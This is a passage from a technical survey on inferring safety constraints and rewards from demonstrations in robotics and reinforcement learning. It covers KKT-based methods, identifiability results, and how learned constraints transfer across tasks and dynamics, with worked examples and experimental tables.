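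A 5-by-5 grid with a U-shaped obstacle shows how much the sampled trajectories add. There are initially $2^{25}$, or about 34 million, possible sets of forbidden cells. Four safe demonstrations alone reduce these to 256, and adding every shorter path reduces them to three. No further demonstration can distinguish the remaining three, because no shorter path enters one of the two uncertain cells without the other.

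Chou and colleagues also recorded people steering a simulated car around a box and between trees. Since people don't drive optimally, they treated a trajectory as certainly unsafe only if its objective was more than 10% better than the driver's. For smaller improvements, the assumed probability of being unsafe fell linearly, reaching zero at the driver's own value. The errors were larger than in any of their other experiments, as one would expect when some of the labels are wrong.

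Dividing space into cells works for a car on flat ground but not for an arm with seven joints, because the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. *Learning Parametric Constraints in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2019) replaced the cells with a few parameters, such as the corners of a box, and needed only a simulator when the equations of motion were unavailable. The method still relied on sampling and on demonstrations within a fixed factor of the best possible.

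### Equations in place of samples

Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2020), in *Learning Constraints from Locally-Optimal Demonstrations under Cost Function Uncertainty*, dropped the sampling. They wrote the KKT conditions for every demonstration and used a solver to search for multipliers and a single $\theta$, shared by all demonstrations, that together satisfy all the conditions.

The difficulty is that complementary slackness offers a choice, since either the multiplier or the distance to the limit must be zero. For the robot on the rail, we can express the choice with two variables that are each 0 or 1, and a large constant $M$:

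$$\lambda \le M z_1,\qquad \theta - x \le M z_2,\qquad z_1+z_2\le 1 .$$

At least one of $z_1$ and $z_2$ is zero, so $\lambda=0$ or $\theta=x$. Avoiding a box requires a similar choice, because each point of the path must be left of, right of, above or below the box. For boxes and other shapes with known orientation, all the conditions become linear, so the problem is a mixed-integer linear program, which standard software can solve exactly. If the shape is unknown, the learner can start with one box and add more until a solution exists.

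This method requires less of the demonstrator than the 2018 one. Suppose someone carries a tray around the left side of a table without noticing that the right side is shorter. The 2018 method could sample the shorter path and infer that part of it is forbidden. The KKT conditions only test the demonstrated path against small changes to it, so they support no conclusion about the right side.

The KKT conditions can also reveal much less than sampled trajectories. In one example with a box-shaped obstacle, the sampled trajectories proved that part of the box was forbidden, but the KKT conditions proved nothing, because a wall of zero thickness at the point where each path turned would have explained the demonstrations equally well. With demonstrations on two sides of the box, the KKT conditions were enough to recover it completely, but only because the obstacle was already known to be a box.

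### Certainly safe, certainly unsafe and unsure

Usually many values of $\theta$ satisfy the conditions. Let $\mathcal{F}$ be the set of all of them. Chou and colleagues call a point guaranteed safe if every $\theta$ in $\mathcal{F}$ permits it, and guaranteed unsafe if every $\theta$ in $\mathcal{F}$ forbids it:

$$\mathcal{G}_{\text{safe}} = \bigcap_{\theta\in\mathcal{F}} \{p : g(p,\theta)\le 0\},\qquad \mathcal{G}_{\text{unsafe}} = \bigcap_{\theta\in\mathcal{F}} \{p : g(p,\theta)> 0\}.$$

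For the robot that halts at 3, $\mathcal{F}$ contains every $\theta \geq 3$, so positions up to 3 are guaranteed safe and no position is guaranteed unsafe. For the robot that halts at 2, $\mathcal{F}$ contains only $\theta=2$, so positions up to 2 are guaranteed safe and all positions beyond it are guaranteed unsafe.

These labels are correct because the true $\theta$ satisfies the KKT conditions of every demonstration and so belongs to $\mathcal{F}$. The true constraint therefore permits anything that all members of $\mathcal{F}$ permit and forbids anything they all forbid. The guaranteed safe and unsafe sets are thus inner approximations, meaning that each lies within the corresponding true region but may not cover all of it. A planner that stays within the guaranteed safe set can't break the constraint, although it may find no route to its goal.

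To classify a point, the learner adds the requirement that the point is forbidden and runs the solver again. If no solution exists, the point is guaranteed safe. The learner also runs the solver with the requirement that the point is safe, and if both runs have solutions, it classifies the point as "unsure".

The guarantee depends on the true $\theta$ being in $\mathcal{F}$, which requires the demonstrations to be exactly optimal and the constraint to have exactly the assumed form. Real demonstrations usually don't meet these requirements. For example, if two robots on the same rail stop at 2 and 1.9, no single $\theta$ satisfies the KKT conditions for both. In such cases, Chou and colleagues minimize the total violation of stationarity and complementary slackness while still permitting every demonstrated point. Here the solver returns $\theta=2$ and treats the second robot's shortfall as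 error. This estimate is sensible but has no guarantee, because nobody knows in general how far a slightly suboptimal motion can depart from the KKT conditions.

The objective can also be uncertain, as long as it belongs to a known family. The behavior this family allows matters more than its size. In one test, the method completely recovered a box despite 20 unknown weights, because every weight was positive and penalized longer paths. With only two weights, which could be negative, it recovered nothing with certainty, because the demonstrator might have preferred long paths and taken the detour even without an obstacle.

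### A robot bartender

Chou and colleagues tried the method on five human demonstrations. In virtual reality, people guided a model of a seven-jointed Kuka arm to serve drinks to a customer at a bar. The learner assumed that they were minimizing joint movement, and it had to find 15 numbers: five for the edges of the bar top and cabinet, six for how far the glass could tilt and turn, and four for a zone around the customer that the arm should stay out of. The zone reflects a social rule, since an arm that sweeps in from above or from the side may seem aggressive to the customer.

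The solver took 17 seconds to fit all 15 numbers, and each later query about whether a region was safe or unsafe took 12 to 16 seconds. The guarantee didn't apply because the demonstrations were suboptimal, but the recovered sets still tended to be cautious. The study shows that five demonstrations can be enough when an engineer has already listed the kinds of limits to look for. However, the arm was virtual and its model covered only joint positions, so the test did not involve errors in predicting how a heavy machine moves.

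Chaubey, Verdoja and Kyrki (2024), in *Jointly Learning Cost and Constraints from Demonstrations for Safe Trajectory Generation*, used simulations and a physical robot, and did not assume that they knew the objective. They first estimate the weights of a quadratic objective from stretches of a demonstration where the unknown constraints seem to have no effect. Then they attribute the remaining deviations to constraints. In the rail example, this would mean learning the target from robots that reached it before explaining why others fell short. Their experiments confirm that a wrong objective leads to wrong constraints. The method needs some unconstrained stretches, and a limit that affected the arm throughout the demonstration would leave none.

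### Robots that make way for each other

When two robots share a space, each is a moving obstacle for the other. Suppose two robots on the rail have targets at 3 and 4 and must stay at least $\theta$ apart. If the first halts at 2 and the second at its target, 4, the first robot's multiplier is 2, so the distance constraint is active and $\theta=2$. A learner that treats the pair as one planner minimizing the sum of both objectives cannot explain these positions, because halting at 2.5 and 4.5 would have kept the same distance and halved the sum.

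A generalized Nash equilibrium can explain interacting agents' demonstrations. In this equilibrium, no agent can improve its own objective by changing only its own plan within the constraints. *Level-2 Inverse Games for Inferring Agents' Estimates of Others' Objectives* (2025) uses a local version that considers only nearby plans. Each agent's plan then satisfies its own KKT conditions, with the others' plans held fixed, and the learner can solve all of these conditions together for the shared constraint. *Constraint Learning in Multi-Agent Dynamic Games From Demonstrations of Local Nash Interactions* (Zhang, Chiu and Chou, 2026) does this, extending KKT-based inference from single demonstrators to interacting ones.

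The choice of equilibrium is also an assumption about behavior. *Inverse Linear Quadratic Gaussian Games* (2026) considers games in which all agents have the same multiplier for a shared constraint. On the rail, this would force the two robots to give way equally, ruling out cases where one yields and the other carries on, which is common between drivers and pedestrians.

### Counterexamples from a learned model

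All the KKT methods so far need differentiable equations of motion, which a designer may not have for a walking robot. In October 2026, Zhang and colleagues replaced the equations with a neural network trained on the demonstrations to predict the next state.

Zhang and colleagues first tested this on four simulated robots, using one expert trajectory for each and constraints of known form with one unknown number. For a quadcopter, the method recovered an obstacle's squared radius of 64 exactly. For a swimmer, it estimated a squared radius of 0.048 instead of 0.04, making the radius about 10% too large. It estimated a running robot's position limit as −2.98, close to the true limit of −3. For a four-legged robot with the same limit, the estimate was −2.05, an error they link to demonstrations that satisfied the KKT conditions poorly. ICSDICE, an offline ICRL method described in a later section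 that also learns from possibly unsafe data, had a similar error on the four-legged robot and a much larger one on the running robot.

When the form of the constraint is unknown, a second network has to represent it, and the demonstrations cover only permitted states. Counterfactual KKT supplies the missing examples by simulating alternatives:

1. Take 24 consecutive steps from a demonstration and add random noise to the actions.
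2. Predict the outcome of both the original and the altered actions with the learned dynamics.
3. Keep the altered version if it earns more reward, including an estimate of what could follow.
4. Train the constraint network to rate the kept versions as forbidden and to satisfy a simplified form of the KKT conditions on the demonstrations.

Step 3 uses the same logic as the 2018 sampler, except that it also relies on the learned dynamics being accurate.

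Both parts of the training in step 4 were necessary. When trained with only the simulated alternatives, the network rejected every transition in the benchmark's set of suboptimal behavior, including the permitted ones. With only the KKT part, it accepted too many forbidden transitions on four of five tasks. The KKT part is a loose approximation because it considers each step separately. When Zhang and colleagues applied the KKT conditions to whole trajectories instead, the calculation failed numerically on two tasks and the reward collapsed on the others.

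In four simulated mazes, the overlap between the learned and true forbidden regions averaged 0.71 for Counterfactual KKT, 0.43 for ICSDICE, and 0.38 for SMODICE, an imitation method adapted for the comparison. An overlap of 0 means none and 1 means a perfect match. For every method, the 15% of positions with the highest scores were marked as forbidden, so the comparison tests whether a method ranks positions correctly, not where it would draw the boundary.

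The harder tests used five simulated robots. The table gives the number of steps per 1,000-step episode that broke the true constraint, as the mean and standard deviation over ten runs.

| Robot | What the constraint forbids | ICSDICE | Counterfactual KKT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged | Forward speed above 0.5 | 87.5 ± 117.0 | 2.8 ± 0.9 |
| Four-legged | Combined joint speed above 1 | 82.3 ± 56.1 | 15.3 ± 4.2 |
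| Hopper | Foot angle beyond 0.3 | 110.6 ± 26.6 | 17.6 ± 21.2 |
| Runner | Position below −3 | 83.0 ± 58.9 | 54.3 ± 48.9 |
| Walker | Forward speed above 1 | 170.1 ± 106.9 | 74.3 ± 56.3 |

Counterfactual KKT had fewer violations in every row, although the runner's results vary so much that the difference could be due to chance. SMODICE broke the walker's speed limit less often than either method, but earned much less reward. IQ-Learn, which imitates the expert without learning a constraint, earned very little reward on several tasks. None of these results comes close to satisfying a hard constraint, and the walker still exceeded its speed limit in 7% of its steps.

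The constraint networks also used more demonstrations. They trained on about 50,000 expert steps per robot, usually 50 full episodes, whereas known constraint forms needed one trajectory per robot. Inverse optimal control therefore needs few demonstrations largely because the form of the constraint is known. Counterfactual KKT learned its constraints from safe demonstrations only, but the experiment as a whole also used unsafe data. The policies that produced the table trained on the benchmark's 200,000 suboptimal steps as well, after the learned constraint had filtered them.

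Zhang and colleagues prove a bound on how much errors in the learned dynamics affect the recovery of constraints whose form is known. Near a given solution, a small change in the dynamics network moves the recovered parameter by at most a constant times the size of the change, provided that the same constraints stay active. The bound does not cover large errors, and they did not test deliberately corrupted dynamics. Large errors are plausible because the network learns only from expert steps but has to predict the results of violent ones. On the five robots, the noise was so strong that more than 60% of the altered actions hit the control limits.

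On every task, at least 92% of the kept alternatives contained a state that was truly forbidden, which offers some indirect reassurance. This check uses the predicted states, so it doesn't show that the robot would have reached them. That may not matter much for a constraint on states, because a forbidden state is a correct example however the network arrived at it. The greater danger is an alternative that stays within the permitted region and seems to earn more reward only because the prediction is wrong.

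Even seemingly small errors in the reward can do harm. Stationarity depends on the reward's gradient, which is how the reward changes with small changes in the motion, and a network can predict rewards accurately while getting the gradient wrong. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the runner's known reward with such a network, violations rose from 54 to 134 per episode. Training the network to match the true gradient as well reduced them to 51, but someone who already had that gradient would have little need to learn the reward.

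## Can behavior separate a constraint from a reward?

A delivery driver who never enters a certain street may be obeying a sign, or she may have no customers there and no need to pass through. Most of the methods so far distinguish these cases by assuming that the learner knows the reward.

If the reward is known, the learner only has to find constraints that fit the demonstrations. Otherwise, it has to find a reward and constraints that together fit them. Neither problem has a unique answer, but the second is far more ambiguous.

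### With the reward known

Yue, Li and Liu (2024), in *Provably Efficient Exploration in Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, describe the whole set of cost functions that fit an expert. They compare each action with the expert's own behavior in the same state. The advantage of an action is the extra total reward from taking it once and then following the expert's policy. A cost function fits if it meets three conditions:

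- An action that the expert takes leads to the same expected total cost as her policy does from that state.
- An action that she never takes, although its advantage is positive, leads to a higher expected cost.
- An action that she never takes and whose advantage is zero or negative leads to no extra cost.

For the ten travelers who all took route B, route A has an advantage of 1, so it must cost more than B. Route C has an advantage of −1, so the third condition gives it no extra cost. Route C may well be closed, but this condition reflects the usual preference for small constraint sets. The result applies to hard constraints, and to soft constraints if the expert never randomizes.

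Some ambiguity remains even about places the expert had good reason to enter. A car that travels at 20 m/s and brakes at 5 m/s² needs 40 meters to stop, so if it is 30 meters from a wall, it will crash. In *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025) distinguish the failure set, where the crash has already happened, from the backward reachable tube, which also contains every state from which a crash is unavoidable. They prove that forbidding either one leads to the same optimal policies, since a driver who enters the tube can't stay out of the failure set. Safe demonstrations therefore can't distinguish the two, however many there are. They also prove that an idealized version of ICRL, with exact computation and an entropy bonus, recovers the tube after a single round. This makes no difference for the same car, but the learned constraint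 would be too strict for a car that brakes at 10 m/s² and can stop in 20 meters.

### Rewards that differ only by shaping

Suppose now that there are no constraints and only the reward is unknown. Choose any number $\eta(s)$ for each state and change the reward to

$$r'(s,a) = r(s,a) + \eta(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[\eta(s')\big].$$

This change, called potential shaping, subtracts $\gamma\eta(s')$ from the reward on the step that takes the agent into $s'$ and adds $\eta(s')$ one step later, when discounting makes the two amounts equal. Over a whole trajectory, all these terms cancel except $\eta(s_0)$, which depends only on where the agent started. Every policy's return therefore changes by the same amount, so the best policy stays the best.

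A learner could easily mistake such a toll for a penalty on entering a place. Yet no demonstration in that environment can reveal whether the toll is part of the true reward. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, showed that shaping is the only ambiguity left if the expert follows the maximum causal entropy model and the learner knows her policy exactly. One reward that fits is $\log \pi(a|s)$, and adding all possible shaping terms gives the rest. (The reward here is in units where the entropy bonus has a weight of one.)

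The expert's randomness makes this possible. An expert who takes the best action 88% of the time shows how much better that action is than the alternatives, whereas one who always took it would show only that it was best.

### A cap on one action

The result no longer holds when a constraint is active. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2023) shows this with a single state and two actions. The first action has a reward of 0 and the second a reward of 2, but the expert may take the second with probability at most 3/4. In CMDP terms, the second action has a cost of 1, and the budget on the average cost per step is 0.75.

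Let $p$ be the probability of the second action. The expert maximizes her average reward plus the entropy of her choice:

$$2p - p\log p - (1-p)\log(1-p), \qquad \text{with derivative } \; 2 - \log\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

Without the cap, she would raise $p$ until the derivative reached zero, at $p = e^2/(1+e^2) \approx 0.88$. With the cap, she stops at 0.75, where the derivative is still $2-\log 3 \approx 0.90$. This derivative is the Lagrange multiplier, the rate at which she would gain if the cap were relaxed.

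A learner who doesn't know about the cap sees odds of 3 to 1 and infers a reward gap of $\log 3 \approx 1.10$. The true gap is 2, and the difference of 0.90 is the multiplier. The inferred reward reproduces the expert's behavior perfectly while the cap is in place. If someone lifts the cap, the inferred reward predicts that the expert will still take the second action 75% of the time, but she will take it 88% of the time.

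A learner that is told about the cap can infer only that the gap is at least 1.10, because any gap that large would have pushed the expert up to the cap. Gaps of 2, 5 and 50 all fit the demonstrations. This range includes the correct gap, which the learner's earlier, precise estimate missed. More demonstrations would not narrow the range, because they would only confirm the 0.75.

A learner that isn't given the rewards or the cap can't determine which action the expert prefers. If the rewards are swapped, so that the first action earns 2 and the second earns 0, the expert would take the first action 88% of the time without a cap. A cap of 25% on that action makes her take the second action 75% of the time, as before.

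The same construction works in any environment. Given a reward that explains the behavior without constraints, we can add a positive multiple of any cost function to it and set the budget to the cost that the expert actually incurs. No policy within that budget can collect more of the added reward than hers does, so her policy remains optimal. If the reward can be anything, then demonstrations from one environment can't rule out any cost function.

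### The general result

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's Theorem 4.5 gives every reward for which a policy is optimal when the costs and budgets are known. Let $\rho$ be the policy's occupancy measure and $f$ the regularizer, a convex function that the agent subtracts from its reward, such as the negative entropy. If some policy satisfies the constraints with room to spare, then $\rho$ is optimal for the reward $r$ exactly when

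$$r \in \partial f(\rho) + \mathcal{U} + \mathcal{C}(\rho) + \mathcal{E}(\rho).$$

Each reward in this set is a sum of four parts:

- $\partial f(\rho)$ is the gradient of the regularizer, or a set of slopes where $f$ has a kink. For entropy it is $\log\pi(a|s)$, the reward that explains the behavior without any constraint.
- $\mathcal{U}$ contains all the shaping terms.
- $\mathcal{C}(\rho)$ contains all sums of nonnegative multiples of the cost functions whose constraints are active. Geometrically this is a cone, and it is just zero if every budget has some slack.
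- $\mathcal{E}(\rho)$ contains every way of lowering the reward of state-action pairs that the policy never visits.

In the two-action example, $\mathcal{U}$ adds the same constant to both rewards, and $\mathcal{C}(\rho)$ raises the second reward by any nonnegative amount. The true reward lies 0.90 along the cone, and the unconstrained learner returns the point where the cone starts.

The last part, $\mathcal{E}(\rho)$, represents the street without customers. It vanishes under entropy regularization, because the expert then tries every action occasionally. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour give an example where it does not vanish, in which they remove the cap and replace the entropy with half the sum of the squared probabilities. The expert now takes the second action every time, and would do so for any gap of 1 or more, so its behavior does not show whether the first action is slightly worse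 or terrible. The result of Cao and colleagues therefore depends on the kind of randomness they assume, which has the expert occasionally try every action, and a careful human driver does not try every wrong turn.

### A constraint that looks like a penalty

The two-action example illustrates a general equivalence. If some policy keeps every cost strictly below its limit and the regularizer is strictly convex, as negative entropy is, then with the right multipliers the penalized reward $r - \sum_i \lambda_i c_i$ gives exactly the same solution as the constrained problem. In the example, the penalized rewards are 0 and 1.10, and an agent with no cap takes the second action 75% of the time. Ordinary IRL can therefore absorb the constraint into the reward here, but this does not show that constraints are unnecessary in general.

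But the right multiplier depends on the rewards, as the choice between a direct route and a detour showed in the first section, and also on the budget and the dynamics. With a cap of 60% the multiplier would be 1.59, and with a cap above 88% it would be zero. If the second action's reward rises from 2 to 3, the constrained expert still takes it 75% of the time, while an agent with the old penalty of 0.90 takes it 89% of the time and breaks the cap. If the reward falls to 1, the cap no longer binds and the expert takes the action 73% of the time, while the penalized agent takes it 52% of the time. A learner that saw the expert act under several rewards could tell the two apart, which is one reason to collect demonstrations of several tasks.

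The equivalence also depends on the entropy bonus. Without it, the capped expert still takes the second action 75% of the time, but the multiplier is now 2 and both penalized rewards are 0. Every policy is then optimal for the penalized reward, including the one that always takes the second action.

Yue, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compared learning a penalty with learning an explicit cost function when the original reward is known. The penalty is easier to learn, judging by their upper bounds on the number of samples needed, which are larger for a cost function by a factor of $1/(1-\gamma)^2$, or 100 for a discount factor of 0.9. They also learned both in four small gridworlds and moved them to versions where the goal was worth 2, 7 or 15 points instead of 1 and the agent's actions were random 10%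 of the time instead of 5%. Agents with the penalties entered forbidden cells, while those with the cost functions learned to avoid them.

This test suits explicit costs particularly well, because a much larger reward at the goal can outweigh a fixed penalty. It also used hard constraints, for which Yue, Wang and colleagues prove that the learned cost function keeps an agent out of any region that is forbidden in both the old and the new environment. The guarantee does not hold with a positive budget, because new dynamics can offset a cost function too, but a cost function still withstands changes in the reward better than a penalty does.

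### When a recovered reward transfers

A learner can take the costs and budgets as given and try to recover only the reward, rather than absorbing the constraint into it. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour asked when such a reward still gives the right policy after the environment changes. Their Theorem 4.12 assumes a regularizer that, like entropy, keeps the expert trying every action. Under that assumption, the recovered reward gives the right policy for all small changes in the dynamics and all budgets if and only if every reward that fits the demonstrations equals the true one up to a constant.

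Shaping alone is enough to violate this condition. A learned reward attaches the shaping term for entering a state to the action that used to lead there. If that action now leads to a different state, the agent still receives the entry term for the old state but receives the exit term for the new one, so the two no longer cancel. In an environment with 36 states, shaping can vary in 36 independent directions, and only one of them, adding the same constant to every state, is harmless. The condition therefore always fails when there is more than one state and the reward is unrestricted.

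The remedy they propose is to restrict the reward in advance. Suppose that it is a weighted sum of known features, $r = \Phi w$, and write $\Xi$ for the matrix whose columns span all shaping terms and all cost functions. If

$$\operatorname{rank}[\Phi,\,\Xi] = \operatorname{rank}\Phi + \operatorname{rank}\Xi,$$

then no reward built from the features, except zero, can also be built from shaping and costs. The demonstrations then single out the true reward exactly, without even a free constant. In the two-action example, shaping and the cost together already span every possible reward, so no choice of features can meet the condition.

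The condition is easy to check for someone who knows the dynamics and the cost functions. Its main limitation for constraint inference is that the learner does not know the cost functions and is trying to infer them.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour tested the theory on a grid of 36 cells. Two cells had a reward of 0.5, and two rectangles had a budget that limited how often the agent could be in them. Some learners could assign rewards only to the 20 edge cells, which satisfies the rank condition, while others could assign them to all 36, which does not. The table gives the loss under the true reward, including the entropy bonus, when an agent plans with the learned reward.

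| Learner knows the constraints | Cells that may have a reward | Loss with the original budgets | Loss with the constraints lifted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 20 on the edge | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Yes | All 36 | 0.000 | 0.002 |
| No | 20 on the edge | 0.10 | 0.29 |
| No | All 36 | 0.01 | 0.59 |

All four learners received the expert's exact occupancy measure, so a lack of data can't explain the differences. Having the constraints mattered much more than meeting the rank condition, whose failure worsened the result by only 0.002 here. Of the learners trained without the constraints, the one with more freedom did better under the original budgets but worse once the constraints were removed. Its reward could imitate more of the constraints' effect, and that effect remained in the reward after the constraints were gone.

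### Living with the ambiguity, or reducing it

Often the learner doesn't need the exact reward. In *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) propose keeping every reward that fits the evidence and choosing the answer with the smallest worst-case loss over that set. If even this answer has a large worst-case loss, the evidence is too weak for the intended application. They list constrained planning with known costs as one application.

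How much the ambiguity matters depends on what the learner has to decide. Suppose we know the capped expert's reward gap is at most 5, so it lies between 1.10 and 5. If the learner only has to decide which action earns more, the ambiguity is harmless, because every candidate reward favors the second action. If it has to estimate the size of the gap, the estimate with the smallest worst-case error is the midpoint, 3.05, which could be off by as much as 1.95. Most methods would pick one of the candidate rewards without reporting this possible error.

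The alternative is to collect demonstrations in more than one environment. Cao and colleagues showed that demonstrations from two agents with the same reward but different dynamics or discount rates can identify that reward up to a constant, because a shaping term that cancels in one environment usually doesn't cancel in the other. With a finite number of demonstrations, it also matters how much the environments differ. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) constructs two environments that pass the exact test for identifiability, although actions have no effect in one and hardly any in the other. The true reward with its sign reversed explains both experts' behavior almost perfectly, but an agent with the reversed reward performs badly in a third environment where actions do matter. The paper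 replaces the yes-or-no test with the angles between the two sets of shaping terms, which measure how different the environments are.

Choosing environments well can reduce the number of demonstrations needed. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) first cycle through all the available dynamics to roughly estimate the reward. They then request each demonstration under the dynamics that depend most on the least certain parts of the reward. The worst loss across the available dynamics shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of rounds, and in their experiments the method needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than the alternatives. They assume that the reward is linear in known features and that there are no safety constraints.

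With constraints, varying the dynamics may not be enough, because the expert can be at her budget limit in every environment. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour suggested in 2023 that learners might use experts with different constraints as well as different dynamics. For the two-action expert, changing the cap to 0.9 would be enough. She would settle at 0.88 without reaching the cap, and her log-odds would give the true reward gap of 2.

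## When does a learned constraint carry over to new tasks and dynamics?

A kitchen robot that has learned not to break plates while making toast should also not break them while clearing the table. Such reuse is the main reason to learn a constraint, because a robot that only had to repeat the demonstrated task could copy the demonstrator. Between demonstration and use, the task (the reward) can change, and so can the dynamics (how the robot and its surroundings respond to an action). A constraint can carry over to a new task but not to new dynamics, or the reverse.

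### What a single task leaves open

The kitchen example comes from *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (Kim, Swamy and colleagues, 2023), which explains why demonstrations of one task are often not enough. Learners usually receive an entropy bonus, so they occasionally try every reachable state. The constraint that best distinguishes the learner from the expert therefore forbids every state the expert did not visit. On the small grid in the first section, the learner forbade six cells, although a two-cell wall would have explained the detour. It could repeat that trip perfectly, but its constraint would rule out most others.

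More tasks on the same grid remove the excess. Suppose a second expert starts in the bottom left corner and moves one cell right and then one cell up to her goal. A third makes the mirror-image trip from the bottom right corner. Together they enter four of the six forbidden cells, so those four must be permitted, and only the two wall cells remain forbidden.

### A game with many policies and one constraint

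Kim and colleagues treat constraint learning as a game. One player picks a policy $\pi$ that earns as much reward as possible under the current constraint. The other picks a cost function $c$, from a class $\mathcal{F}_c$ of candidates, that charges the learner's policies as much as possible compared with the expert's policy $\pi_E$. If $J(\pi,f)$ is the expected total of $f$ over an episode, the game for one task is

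$$\max_{c\in\mathcal{F}_c}\;\max_{\lambda>0}\;\min_{\pi}\;\; J(\pi_E,\,r-\lambda c)-J(\pi,\,r-\lambda c).$$

When the learner finds a policy that earns more than the expert's, the difference becomes negative, and the constraint player looks for a cost that cancels the advantage. With $K$ tasks, every task has its own reward, policy and multiplier, but all of them share one cost function:

$$\max_{c\in\mathcal{F}_c}\;\min_{\pi^{1:K}}\;\max_{\lambda^{1:K}>0}\;\;\sum_{i=1}^{K}\Big[J(\pi^i_E,\,r^i-\lambda^i c)-J(\pi^i,\,r^i-\lambda^i c)\Big].$$

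A visit by any one of the experts now counts against forbidding a state.

For a single task, Kim and colleagues prove that enough rounds of the game produce a constraint under which the learner gets at least as much reward as the expert and incurs barely more true cost. The expert needn't be optimal, but the true constraint has to be among the candidates. New tasks are harder. Identifying the true constraint exactly would take about as many different experts as there are state-action pairs, all of them right at the constraint's limit, so a grid of 25 cells with four actions would take about a hundred experts.

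They consider that goal too ambitious and prove a weaker result about tasks drawn at random from a fixed distribution. With enough training tasks, the learner does nearly as well as the experts in both reward and true cost on new tasks from that distribution. The number of training tasks required grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidate constraints, but it quadruples when the tolerated error is halved. The guarantee is about average performance across tasks, so the learner could still do badly on a rare task.

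Kim and colleagues first tested their method on a simulated four-legged robot, one task at a time. The constraint was either a speed limit of 0.75 or a sloping line that the robot must not cross. The learner recovered both limits because it was given the relevant quantities and only had to fit a linear function of them. When noise was added to the expert's actions, the learner no longer found the exact limits, but its policy was as safe as the expert's and got more reward.

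The multi-task test used a 100-cell maze and ten tasks, each with its goal in a different cell of the right-hand column. The robot could pass through walls at a cost of 1 per step. The table compares the learned walls with the real ones, using counts from the maps that Kim and colleagues published.

| How the learner used the demonstrations | Real wall cells found (of 36) | Free cells marked as wall (of 64) | Goals blocked (of 10) |
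|---|---|---|---|
| One task only | 36 | 15 | 7 |
| Ten constraints learned separately, then averaged | 36 | 16 | 6 |
| Ten constraints learned separately, taking the strictest | 36 | 33 | 10 |
| One constraint learned from all ten tasks | 36 | 0 | 0 |

The middle rows show that having the data is not enough, because when the ten constraints are learned separately, one expert's visit to a cell does not correct the false walls in the other nine. The learner had an expert for every goal, however, so the maze tests how well it recovers walls more than how well it would handle an unfamiliar task.

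### Doing without the rewards

The game requires the reward of every task, but recordings of ordinary traffic don't include what each driver wanted, such as to get somewhere quickly or to keep to the right. *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (Lindner, Chen and colleagues, 2023) avoids this problem by relying only on the fact that the demonstrations were safe.

They summarize each driver by the expected totals of a few features, written $f(\pi)$. Suppose the features are seconds spent over the speed limit and seconds spent too close to the car ahead. One driver averages 6 and 2 per trip, and another averages 2 and 6. If the unknown cost is a weighted sum of the features, a policy that averages 4 and 4 costs exactly halfway between the two. Both drivers are within the budget, so this policy is too, whatever the weights and the budget are. The same holds for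 any other blend of safe policies, which gives the safe set

$$S=\Big\{\pi:\; f(\pi)=\sum_{i=1}^{k}\lambda_i f(\pi_i),\;\;\lambda_i\ge 0,\;\;\sum_i\lambda_i=1\Big\}.$$

Geometrically, this is the convex hull of the demonstrators' feature totals. Each flat face of the hull is a linear limit on the totals, so it acts as a cost function with its own budget. An ordinary CMDP solver can then plan for any new reward. The argument doesn't depend on why the demonstrators behaved as they did, so they don't have to be efficient.

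The hull can leave out policies that are safe. In this example, a driver who averages 3 and 3 looks safer than the blend at 4 and 4, but she lies outside the hull because the method doesn't assume that either feature is harmful. Lindner and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, no larger set is guaranteed to be safe. For any policy outside the hull, some constraint would make it unsafe and still leave every demonstrator optimal for some reward. Covering the whole true safe set can take a great many demonstrators, because with ten features and ten constraints it may have on the order of 100,000 corners.

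Kim and colleagues object that such a learner only replays what the experts did and may do very badly on a new task. This is largely right when rewards are linear in the features, because the best point of the hull is then always a corner, and each corner is one of the demonstrations. Lindner and colleagues' own comparison supports the objection. In their gridworlds, picking the best demonstrated policy earned exactly as much reward as their method until the dynamics changed.

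The hull is more useful than replay when the dynamics change. The blending argument doesn't depend on how the world responds to actions, so a policy whose totals lie in the hull is safe in any environment with the same features, costs and budgets. In the gridworlds, moves went in a random direction 20% of the time during the demonstrations and never during the evaluation. The hull method stayed safe, while the replayed policies broke the constraints. But a new environment may not allow any policy whose totals lie in the hull.

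In a driving simulator, the method learned from demonstrations of cars turning left and right at an intersection, then had to drive straight across. With about 200 demonstrations it achieved high returns, and every policy it found inside the hull was safe. When the optimizer found no such policy, which happened mostly with small hulls, the car used a default controller that waits in front of the intersection and gets no reward. Part of the method's safety record therefore comes from runs in which the car only waited.

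### Demonstrators with different tastes

Lindner and colleagues ignore what the demonstrators wanted. Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, try to learn it along with the constraint. Their method, MOCI, which appeared in May 2026, starts from a pile of recordings without names on them. It assumes that there are $K$ types of people who weight the same features differently but obey the same prohibitions. If type $k$ makes up a share $p_k$ of the population and has reward $R_k$, a permitted trajectory has probability

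$$P(\tau\mid C)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}p_k\,\frac{e^{R_k(\tau)}}{Z_k(C)} .$$

The algorithm estimates how likely each trajectory is to come from each type and refits each type's reward with maximum entropy IRL. It then adds forbidden states with Scobee and Sastry's greedy search, applied to the likelihood of all the trajectories together.

In the test, ten simulated walkers preferred grass, ten preferred rocks, and none could enter water. MOCI correctly learned that water was forbidden and identified both preferences, but it also forbade some ordinary tiles that no walker had happened to cross. Its mean squared error on the 25-cell grid was 0.027, or about two thirds of a cell, compared with 0.25 for McPherson and colleagues' method and 0.36 for Anwar and colleagues' method.

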